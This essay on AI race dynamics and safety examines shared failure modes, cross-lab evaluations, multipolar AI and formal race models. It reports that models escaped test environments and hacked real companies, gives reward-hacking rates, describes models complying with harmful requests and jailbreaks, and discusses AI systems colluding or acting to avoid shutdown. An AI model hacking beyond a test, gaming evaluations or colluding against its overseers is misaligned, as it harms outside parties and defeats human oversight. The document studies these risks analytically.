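People who change jobs take their methods and assumptions with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for instance. Such moves spread both good and bad safety practices, so they probably lower each project's chance of failing while making the remaining failures more alike.

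Of the things the projects share, safety methods are the most worrying. Most developers rely on people, or other models, to rate a model's answers during training. If raters can't tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest, every developer that relies on them has the same problem. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar errors was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which fits the suspicion that shared training methods produce shared flaws but doesn't prove it.

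Methods that look different may also be alike. Goel and colleagues cite "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Its inventors proposed using it alongside training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but later research found that the two methods work in much the same way.

Finally, OpenAI and Anthropic use the same handful of small outside testing groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) argues that evaluators are closely tied to the AI industry through their funders and through staff who move between the two. If he is right, several evaluators could have the same blind spot even though they are separate organisations.

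### One contractor and four developers

In 2026, a common-cause failure occurred in the testing of AI models. Irregular, an Israeli company, tests how well AI models can hack into computer systems. Between July and September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had reached real companies' systems during such tests. Irregular then confirmed that all four disclosures, which had looked like separate losses of control, concerned the same issue, as Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

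The main cause was that Irregular's test environments had access to the open internet by mistake, while the models had been told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which neither company noticed until a review in July. Meta likewise blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Hamit's *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026).

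A second mistake made things worse. Irregular's engineers had invented a company as the target for one test, and its name happened to match a real internet domain. Some models that could not reach the invented company searched for it online and found the real domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot.

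Irregular and Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagree about how much of this was one failure. Irregular traces it to a single test scenario and says the cases were not materially separate. Woodward objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident", as quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Anthropic's account partly supports him, because its three incidents arose in three different scenarios. The matching name can explain only one of them, while the open connection played a part in all three.

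OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. That incident doesn't belong here because the models exploited an unknown flaw in OpenAI's own test environment. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* rightly warns against treating the two failures as one.

In this case, a mistake by one contractor, Irregular, undermined the outside tests that four companies had each paid for, so counting them as four separate safeguards would have been wrong. The mistake was also hard to detect by comparing the companies, because none of them stood out. But once the fault was found, Irregular could disable the affected test for every customer at once. With four contractors, there would probably have been four different mistakes to find.

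### What real diversity would take

Knight and Leveson doubted that separate teams would become different enough by chance. They pointed to hardware designers, who look for ways several parts could fail together and change the design to prevent such failures. Similarly, a government or group of funders could find out what the leading AI projects share and pay some of them to use different training data, safety methods and testers.

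Making the projects independent would be expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that writing N independent versions of a program costs around N times as much as writing one. Language models have made ordinary programs much cheaper to write, but they have not done the same for frontier models. A company that gives up the best-known training method may also fall behind, so competition pushes developers towards the same techniques, even though variety is one of the main benefits people expect from competition.

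It is less clear whether diversity must also make models worse. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier work showing that prediction tasks often have many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. So in principle, one could choose equally good models that fail on different cases. But Goel and colleagues call making a large language model less similar to others without harming its capabilities an open problem.

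Suppose every alternative to the shared safety method is worse. In the example at the start of this section, if one success is enough, three projects with completely independent methods would be as safe as the three that share a cause even if each failed roughly 37% of the time instead of 10%. But if one failure is enough for disaster, each independent project would have to fail less than 7% of the time to be an improvement. Methods worse than the shared one can't meet that standard, so diversity does harm and everyone should use the single best method. Paying for a variety of methods therefore makes sense only for someone who believes that a safe project could contain most of the damage from an unsafe one.

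Defenders of having several projects can reply that technically similar projects may still differ in who governs them, what they are rewarded for and which country's laws they obey. These differences matter when the failure is a bad decision, such as releasing a model too early, hiding an accident or helping a government spy on its citizens, because two companies with almost identical models could still make different choices.

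The Irregular case offers some evidence for this reply. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, and OpenAI and Meta followed within a week. Google confirmed its own only in September. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had not thought the incidents warranted public disclosure because, in its view, they had not harmed the affected companies. With only one project, the public would have depended on one company's judgment about what to disclose, and that company might have judged as Google did.

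But these four are all American companies that compete for many of the same customers and investors, so their incentives differ less than their governance does. Chinese developers answer to a different government, which makes it less likely that one state's bad decision would affect every project, but they are still in the race. If news of a rival's breakthrough leads every developer to shorten its testing in the same month, the rivalry is a common cause of failure. Differences in governance or nationality will protect against this only if they make at least one developer willing to wait.

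## Rival developers and rival AI systems as checks on each other

A developer is more likely to wait if it would lose customers, staff or a regulator's goodwill by hurrying. Safety competition, often called a race to the top, is rivalry in which developers gain by being safer. Besides giving developers a reason to examine each other's systems, it could lead them to publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and to build safer systems if customers want them and can tell which systems are safer, as Forethought suggests.

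Developers can also copy each other's good practices. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress at the frontier and promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied, "a great idea, and we will do the same" (quoted in International Business Times, *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*). Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to make them, but said they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The practice spread quickly but in a weaker form, and a company that wants credit for matching a rival only has to match what outsiders can see.

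Rivals also give unhappy staff somewhere to go. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that the company had come to put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic the same month. If OpenAI had been the only project, he could still have complained but would have had nowhere comparable to continue his work. Departures can put pressure on a whole industry too. EFE's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* reports that the calls to slow down in September 2026 came after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade.

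Speaking up can put an employee's job at risk, though. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Departures can also make a company less careful, because the most worried employees are the most likely to leave.

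### Whether anyone can tell which systems are safe

Suppose that making a model safe costs a developer $30 million, and that customers will pay $100 million more in total for a model that has passed a safety test. The developer gains from the work only to the extent that it makes a pass more likely:

expected gain = (pass rate of safe models − pass rate of unsafe models) × extra revenue from a pass

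If safe models pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 80%, the work brings in $10 million but leaves the developer with a $20 million net loss. The work pays for itself only if the two pass rates are at least 30 percentage points apart. With a poor test, a developer may also find it cheaper to train an unsafe model to pass.

Current tests are probably poor at separating safe models from unsafe ones when it comes to the most serious dangers. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to learn much about other settings from test results. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, says tests are getting less accurate as AI systems become more complex. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*,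 describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argues that common tests based on single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A model may refuse a harmful request at first, then comply after the user rephrases it several times.

Other faults are easier to measure. The testing company Gray Swan publishes a comparison of how often models reward hack, or get a high score without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. A buyer can act on differences that large. But Gray Swan also tests how easily attackers can take over a model with hidden instructions, and two other Google models did best on that test, so the results don't clearly show which company is safest.

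Reward hacking and hidden instructions harm customers, so customers have a reason to care about them. A business loses money when a model fakes its work, but gains almost nothing if the same model is a little less likely to help a stranger make a weapon. Competition for customers should therefore improve everyday reliability most and reduce catastrophic risk least. Pressure to reduce catastrophic risk would have to come from developers' staff, who know more than customers do, or from regulators, who are supposed to act for the public.

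### The 2025 exchange of tests

A rival can run better tests than most customers can. In June and July 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and on 27 August both published the results. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the other could test how the models themselves behave.

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In their most labour-intensive test, an AI auditor built on Claude played a user and tried to lead each model into bad behaviour over long conversations. A Claude model then scored the results.

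They found no model that was egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's best models on most tests. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests when their instructions encouraged it. These requests included planning attacks on sporting events and making bombs, and the models usually complied when simply asked. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same faults but resisted more. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially prone to encouraging users who seemed delusional, usually after first suggesting they get help.

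OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The two Claude models were better than any other model tested at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. On questions meant to catch invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and invented more facts.

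Both companies published results in which the other's models beat their own, so the exercise was more than advertising. But the comparisons are rough. Bowman and colleagues used software designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made errors using tools in about 6% of all conversations. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions used prompts that people had developed to defeat OpenAI's models, which gave Claude an advantage. Claude also scored the conversations, which is a weakness because Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models that resemble them.

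When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for faults, the exercise may have contributed to improvements in newer models, but the evidence for that is weak. OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-5, was much less sycophantic and harder to misuse. But it launched GPT-5 before publishing the test results, credited part of the improvement to a new training method, and said that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities. Anthropic reported progress on misuse in Claude Opus 4.1, which also came out before the reports. The exercise also couldn't have stopped a dangerous release, since both companies tested only models that the public was already using.

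OpenAI said it was critical that AI laboratories keep holding each other accountable. But Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and require knowledge of unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use could reach more developers. Commercial rivalry was another obstacle. SQ Magazine reports that Anthropic had recently restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over violations of its terms of service.

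### Attempts at a second exchange

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models again. Under the terms reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), each company would get access to the models that the other already sold, and neither would keep the other's data.

It is unclear what became of the deal. Rai describes the talks in September as ongoing. The original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, places the idea in the recent past, before that year's cybersecurity incidents. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, repeats a podcast's claim that the companies abandoned the idea for unknown reasons. The companies most likely came close to an agreement earlier in the year but did not sign it.

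Ehsan's explanation of why such deals are hard is more useful than his account of this one. A tester learns where a rival's model breaks, which is normally a trade secret, and could use the model's outputs to train a cheaper one. Testing also creates legal risk, because a company that releases a model after a rival has warned against it leaves written proof that it knew of the danger. The first company to accept testing takes on this risk, and others can avoid it by refusing. Ehsan concludes that a rule binding everyone would work better than a voluntary deal. He also warns that two dominant companies certifying each other could keep smaller ones out of the market without making anything much safer.

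Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, proposed a much larger exchange in September 2026, EFE reports. His company would join OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese developers in testing each other's models. These testers would have less in common than two San Francisco companies do, but secrets would be harder to protect, especially between the United States and China.

Technology might reduce that problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial that runs tests inside cryptographically secure environments. If neither side can see the other's material, a rival could test a model without learning how it works or revealing the test. But the developer would still decide what to do about a bad result, and the rival still couldn't delay the release.

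### How safety frameworks spread

The best-known example of copying is the safety framework, in which a company states which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what protections it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published the first from a leading developer in September 2023, and within a year and a half most of the large American developers had one.

| Date | Who published a framework | What governments were doing |
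|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | The White House had obtained voluntary safety promises in July, and Britain was preparing a summit for November |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Britain had asked leading developers for their safety policies before its summit |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | A second summit opened in Seoul a few days later |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and, in draft, xAI | The deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul was about to pass |
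| January 2026 | Large developers in California had to have one | A state law took effect |

Rivalry is a good explanation for the first three frameworks. No law required them, and they closely resemble each other. All three set thresholds of dangerous ability and link them to protections. Once Anthropic had shown that a company could publish such a document and keep competing, a rival without one had to explain why it had none.

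But government pressure explains the dates better. Meta and xAI had as much reason to look responsible in 2024 as in February 2025, but they published only when a deadline arrived. The idea also had a common source in METR, then called ARC Evals, which had helped develop it and encouraged companies to adopt it. Each influence probably depended on the others. Governments could ask for frameworks because working examples existed, and California's lawmakers could write into law what the largest companies already did.

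It is also easier to copy a safety framework than to follow it. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has published a framework, but they can't easily see whether it delays a release when the framework says it should. Some companies also later weakened their commitments. The spread of frameworks is therefore good evidence that rivalry can spread visible practices, but much weaker evidence that it makes AI systems safer.

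Rivals have continued to answer each other in public. Late in 2026 Amodei published a second essay, with proposals for legislation and an account of steps Anthropic had taken on its own. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI released data on how the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how badly they predict text, had changed over time, and suggested that such figures could help the industry pace itself. This information would be useful to anyone trying to slow the industry down, and OpenAI had no legal duty to release it.

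### Anthropic's case for taking part

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns and then built a direct competitor. The company explained why in a March 2023 statement. It expected very powerful AI to arrive whether or not Anthropic took part. It argued that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. It also hoped that working at the frontier would let it influence industry practices and the law.

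Anthropic recognised that it might speed up the race. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic put Claude on sale the following March. Holding Claude back may have delayed the race by some months but did not prevent it. Anthropic has since released models as fast as its rivals, and it launched a new one in the first week of October 2026, even after Amodei had called for a slower pace.

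The obvious objection is that each new "safer" developer adds another competitor to the race. In the June 2026 scores given earlier, Anthropic was less than a month behind OpenAI. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have had a lead of about five months over its nearest rival, Google DeepMind, and so more time to be careful. But this comparison can't settle the matter, because some of Anthropic's researchers and investors would have strengthened OpenAI or Google DeepMind instead, which could have made the lead longer or shorter.

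The objection is stronger because several companies have entered the field with much the same argument. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, Anthropic's wanted a more careful OpenAI, and Musk started xAI in 2023 after criticising both OpenAI and Google. Each group may have been right about the others, but there are now more companies near the frontier as a result. A new founder who thinks she is more careful than everyone else has reason to doubt her judgment, since earlier founders thought the same of themselves.

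The probabilities used earlier show roughly how much safer an entrant has to make the other projects to offset the risk it adds. In the one-failure case, three projects that each have a 10% chance of failing have a 72.9% chance of all being safe. Adding a careful newcomer with a 5% chance of failing lowers this to 69.3%. To make up for that, the newcomer would have to reduce each of the others' chance of failing from 10% to about 8.4%, for example by sharing safety methods or shaming them into better practice. A newcomer with a 10% chance of failing would have to reduce it to about 6.8%.

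That standard does not seem impossible for a careful company to meet, and a single good alignment method could easily be enough. But the calculation leaves out the pressure the newcomer puts on other developers. If its arrival makes them hurry, it has to make up for that harm before it reduces risk overall. Anthropic's case is therefore strongest for safety research that rivals use and weakest for the commercial releases that pay for the research, though the company argues that it can't have one without the other.

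### Many AI systems as a safeguard

The checks described so far depend on people in rival companies. A second argument is that several powerful AI systems would keep each other in order, much as armed states sometimes do.

Altman and Musk made this argument when they and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. Altman thought that many AI systems would probably stop the occasional bad one, just as the decent majority of people can together contain the few who are not. Musk thought the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group had overwhelming power. OpenAI planned to share its research openly for that reason. It later kept its most advanced models closed, and in 2023 its co-founder Ilya Sutskever said the open approach had been a mistake. Rival companies' closed models could still check one another, but the public would then depend on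 those companies' models for protection.

Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on new technologies, makes a wider case for a "multipolar" world in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. In such a world, power is spread over many AI systems, people and organisations, whereas in a "unipolar" world one of them controls everything. She grants that a multipolar world could spread dangerous weapons, tempt someone to try to seize control, and leave everyone stuck in harmful competition. But she argues that people have studied these risks more than those of a unipolar world, in which one organisation could fix its values permanently or fail with nobody to correct it.

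One of her arguments applies directly to deception by an AI system. A single organisation would probably spend less on looking for faults in its AI than a field of developers, researchers and users would together. Ordinary users have often found problems that a company's own testers missed. This is a good argument for having many people examine a system, but a weaker one for having many systems, because one developer could let thousands of outsiders test its model.

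Duettmann also points to seL4, a small piece of software at the core of some secure computers. It gives each part of a computer system only the access its task requires, so an attacker who breaks into one part can't reach the rest. Engineers have proved mathematically that this separation works. A world of AI systems could in principle be protected in the same way, with no part able to bring down the whole. But seL4's engineers designed the separation from the start, whereas nobody has designed the relations between rival companies' AI systems, which run on the same internet and often in the same data centres.

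Having several systems would also let people learn from mistakes. If the first very capable system has a serious flaw but can't take over, people can study what went wrong and build the next one better. Researchers in 2015 would have struggled to say how to make today's language models behave, and their successors worked out much of it by trial and error on weaker models. Trial and error is valuable only as long as people can recover from every failure.

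### What a balance would require

The argument works only if the AI systems have similar power, have different goals, and do not collude against people, and if human interests count in whatever balance they reach.

Whether rivals have similar power depends on how far ahead the leader is and how fast they all improve. If we simplify capability to a single quantity that doubles every *D* months for both a leader and a follower, a lead of *L* months makes the leader 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable. With a lead of one month and a doubling time of three months, the factor is about 1.3, and the follower can still resist. If capability doubles every week, the same lead gives a factor of about 20. Developers currently need months to train a new model, which favours a balance of power. Rivals might not have that time to catch up if an AI could improve itself without a new round of training.

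Several weaker systems could still join forces against a leader, as states have often done. This would help only if they noticed the danger early and trusted each other enough to act. But systems that are good at forming alliances against a dominant AI would presumably also be good at forming them against people, which weakens the argument that rival systems would keep each other in check.

There is some evidence on whether rival systems have different goals. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, working with others at Thinking Machines Lab, wrote more than 300,000 situations that force a model to choose between two principles, such as honesty and kindness. Anthropic reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently, as did some models from the same company. But different answers to hard questions don't imply opposed goals. Two misaligned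 systems might disagree about nearly everything and still both aim to gain computing power and stop humans from switching them off. Leading models also share some errors, which is another reason for doubt.

A balance of power protects those who have power in it. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria were each unwilling to let the others grow much stronger, and they kept the balance by dividing Poland among themselves until nothing was left of it. If AI systems came to hold most of the power, people would be safe only if they kept some of their own, or if enough of the strongest systems cared about them. Having several AI systems can therefore reduce the harm from one alignment failure, but it can't replace alignment altogether.

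Even in a good balance, strong defences that stop a misaligned system from taking control would also stop a well-aligned one from disarming its misaligned rivals, so the world would have to live with both kinds of system for a long time.

### Collusion and harm without collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer who studied AI at the University of Oxford, discussed collusion between AI systems in a long report in 2019 and again in 2022. He thought people could prevent very capable systems from conspiring against them by using systems that differ in their training, knowledge and roles, limiting what the systems can remember and say to each other, and giving each one a narrow task. People could then put the same question to several systems, or ask one to look for faults in another's work.

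With this approach, one honest answer can expose a conspiracy. Suppose five systems could all hide the same danger, and each has a 30% chance of revealing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stay quiet is about 17%, and with ten systems it is under 3%. If they are so alike that they all make the same choice, the chance that all stay quiet is 70% however many there are. People must also be able to check accusations, since a dishonest system could accuse an honest one.

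Rival companies meet some of Drexler's conditions without intending to. They train their models separately, and each would like to know about faults in the others' models. But they are also building agents that work for days, remember their past work and exchange messages with other agents, because customers find these agents useful. Drexler's argument shows that people could prevent collusion if they designed for it, but it gives little reassurance about systems that companies design for other purposes.

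Some of the technology that Duettmann hopes will help people cooperate could also make collusion easier. She describes work by the AI researcher Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that can read each other's code. If a program can check how another will respond, it can safely cooperate where it would otherwise predict betrayal. This would help states or companies keep agreements, but it would also let two AI systems reliably collude against their owners unless people could read the code too.

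In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, many agents from one developer, OpenAI, cooperated. This doesn't settle how rivals' systems would behave, because one developer's agents tend to share their training and often their instructions, so they have little to disagree about. Systems from different companies would have different training and owners, and each owner could reward its own system for reporting the others. It is unknown whether that would be enough to stop them from cooperating. An experiment that mixed leading companies' agents and gave them a reason to conspire would be more informative than the attack.

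Critch raised a different objection, which would hold even if no AI system ever conspired or disobeyed. In a 2021 essay he imagined companies that gradually hand their management over to AI because it is faster and cheaper. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to the automated ones, which trade mostly with each other. Their dealings become too fast and complicated for anyone to follow. Each does roughly what its owners asked, which is to produce and grow. Together they use up resources that people need to live, and by the time this is obvious nobody can stop it.

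Adding rivals does not reduce this danger and may increase it. A company that spends money on protecting people has higher costs than one that doesn't, so competition favours the careless company, whatever goals its managers or AI systems have.

Owners who don't want to die could still fail to agree on limits, even if their AI systems really served them. Such systems would warn the owners early and help them negotiate, so it is reasonable to think that disaster would require some failure of alignment. But people have often understood a shared problem perfectly well and still failed to agree on who should make the sacrifices needed to solve it, as with overfishing. Good advice from an AI system would help the owners understand the problem, but each would still gain by letting the others slow down first.

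## How competition reduces safety in formal models

Economists have long studied this temptation to let others slow down first, usually with formal models. In a model, researchers can add one rival at a time, keep everything else the same, and calculate how much less careful each developer becomes. They can't do this in a real industry, so models are the most direct test of the claim that each added rival lowers safety at every project. But models can only show that the claim follows from certain assumptions, and those assumptions vary a good deal.

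### Skill, safety and enmity

Armstrong and colleagues described the best-known model of an AI race in 2013 and published it in a journal in 2016. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

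Since *s* can't exceed 1, µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. At µ = 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by dropping every precaution while the strongest keeps them all. At µ = 6, doing this closes only a sixth of the gap between them.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

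In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All *n* teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ.
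2. It might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous. This costs it ε/*n*.

Teams keep trimming until the gain equals the cost, which happens at *s* = µ/(*en*). The risk of disaster is therefore:

risk = 1 − µ/(*en*)

With *n* teams, if µ is at least *en*, the teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. When µ and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. A team with more rivals is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by being careless.

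The same formula gives a risk of 67% for three teams and 83% for six. A lone team takes no risk because it has no rivals to beat. In this version of the model, each added team raises the risk, but by less than the one before. The second adds 50 percentage points, the third adds 17, and the sixth adds about three.

### Close rivals and distant ones

Now suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team leads the second by a gap Δ and wants to be as safe as it can without letting the second team overtake it. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team will therefore accept second place as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*.

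When µ and *e* are both 1, the risk is one minus the average gap between the top two teams. The average gap is 1/3 with two teams, which gives a risk of 67%, and 1/6 with five teams, which gives a risk of 83%.

Extra teams do harm here only by making it more likely that one is close behind the leader. A tenth team that everyone knew to be far behind would do no harm.

An enmity of 1 is extreme, and most heads of AI companies would presumably much prefer a rival's success to a disaster. Lower enmity makes the race much safer, but more teams still add risk when capabilities are public. At *e* = 0.1 and µ = 1, the risk with public capabilities falls to about 10% for two teams and 22% for five. If no team knows any capability, even its own, the risk falls to zero in both cases.

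### An exception when capabilities are secret

In the third case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team will probably win even with good precautions, so it has less reason to cut them than a weak team does. Armstrong and colleagues show that a team with capability *x* chooses safety *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or full safety if that number is above 1. The table gives the risk of disaster in all three cases, calculated from their formulas.

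| Importance of skill and enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| µ = 6, *e* = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 18.7% |

When each team knows only its own capability, five teams are riskier than two at µ = 1 but safer at µ = 6. More rivals make a team of any given capability less careful. But the most capable team wins, and the best of five is likely to be more capable than the best of two, so it has less need to take risks.

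At µ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the capability threshold above which a team takes full precautions is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. The chance that every team falls below the threshold is about 6% with two teams and about 3% with five. When this happens, the winner causes a disaster one time in three with two teams but only one time in six with five, because the best of five weak teams tends to be closer to the threshold. At µ = 1, every team is below the threshold, so the reduction in precautions from adding teams has the larger effect.

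The exception is small. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two in the model only when µ is above about 3.8, by which point the risk is already down to about 5%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams didn't know each other's capabilities. Former colleagues who now run rival laboratories would find that last condition hard to meet.

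"Racing to the Precipice" also found that knowing about capabilities can increase risk. In its model, the risk is at least as high when teams know only their own capability, or every team's, as when they know none. Developers in 2026 are somewhere between knowing only their own and knowing everyone's, because anyone can test released models but developers know less about their rivals' models still in training.

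### When the weaker side can win

The highest score always wins in that model, but real research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. They consider two states that race to build a dangerous military technology. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state wins with probability:

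exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. Suppose two states are level and one gives up a tenth of full safety. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5% if *m* is 1, about 65% if *m* is 6, and over 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

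More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners. If *m* is close to zero, neither state takes any risk. So a race may become less safe as it goes on because people see more clearly what it takes to win, even if the rivals and their feelings about each other stay the same.

Whether public information helps also depends on *m*. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the work, describes this as a limit on Armstrong and colleagues' finding, since public information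 is worse than private information only in highly decisive races.

Even in a decisive race, secrecy may not reduce risk much. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas describe the most decisive race possible, and for the same µ and enmity they give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private. The lead among AI companies has also changed often, which suggests that their race has not been very decisive so far. That favours openness about capabilities for now.

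Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with two historical cases. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up the race. American officials, who couldn't see the true numbers, believed they were behind and hurried. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s without setting off a race with its rivals. Both cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, so they are weak evidence for it.

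In the basic model, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, but rivals may also run dangerous tests. When the loser's precautions count too, both sides take fewer of them, because part of each side's care then makes a difference only if it loses, and it has little interest in protecting a rival's victory. With an enmity of 0.9, equal weight on both sides' precautions and no knowledge of capabilities, safety falls to 55% of its level in the winner-only version, wherever that level was below the maximum. Every leading AI company already runs powerful systems, so the version in which losers can also do damage is probably more realistic.

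### Copying whoever does well

In these two models, each side works out its best choice in advance. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead assume that teams copy others who do well. Each team can always be safe, always be careless, or start out safe and then do whatever its rival did in the previous round. Careless teams work *s* times as fast as safe ones (*s* here is a speed, not a level of safety as before), but with probability *p* they suffer a setback and lose everything.

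In a short race for a large prize, the outcome depends on how much carelessness speeds teams up and how much risk it adds. If all teams are safe, they share the prize. If all are careless, they get their shares *s* times as fast but lose them with probability *p*. The teams as a group are therefore better off being safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, that is, if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*.

But a safe team that meets a careless one gets nothing. Over two races, one against each kind of rival, a safe team collects half a prize in total, while a careless team collects one and a half prizes multiplied by *s*(1 − *p*). Safety spreads only if the safe team's total is larger, which requires *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

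If careless teams work one and a half times as fast, these boundaries are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the teams all take the risk and do better as a result. Above 78%, the danger keeps them careful. In between, they would all do better by being careful, but carelessness spreads anyway. Han and colleagues see a case for regulation only in this middle range.

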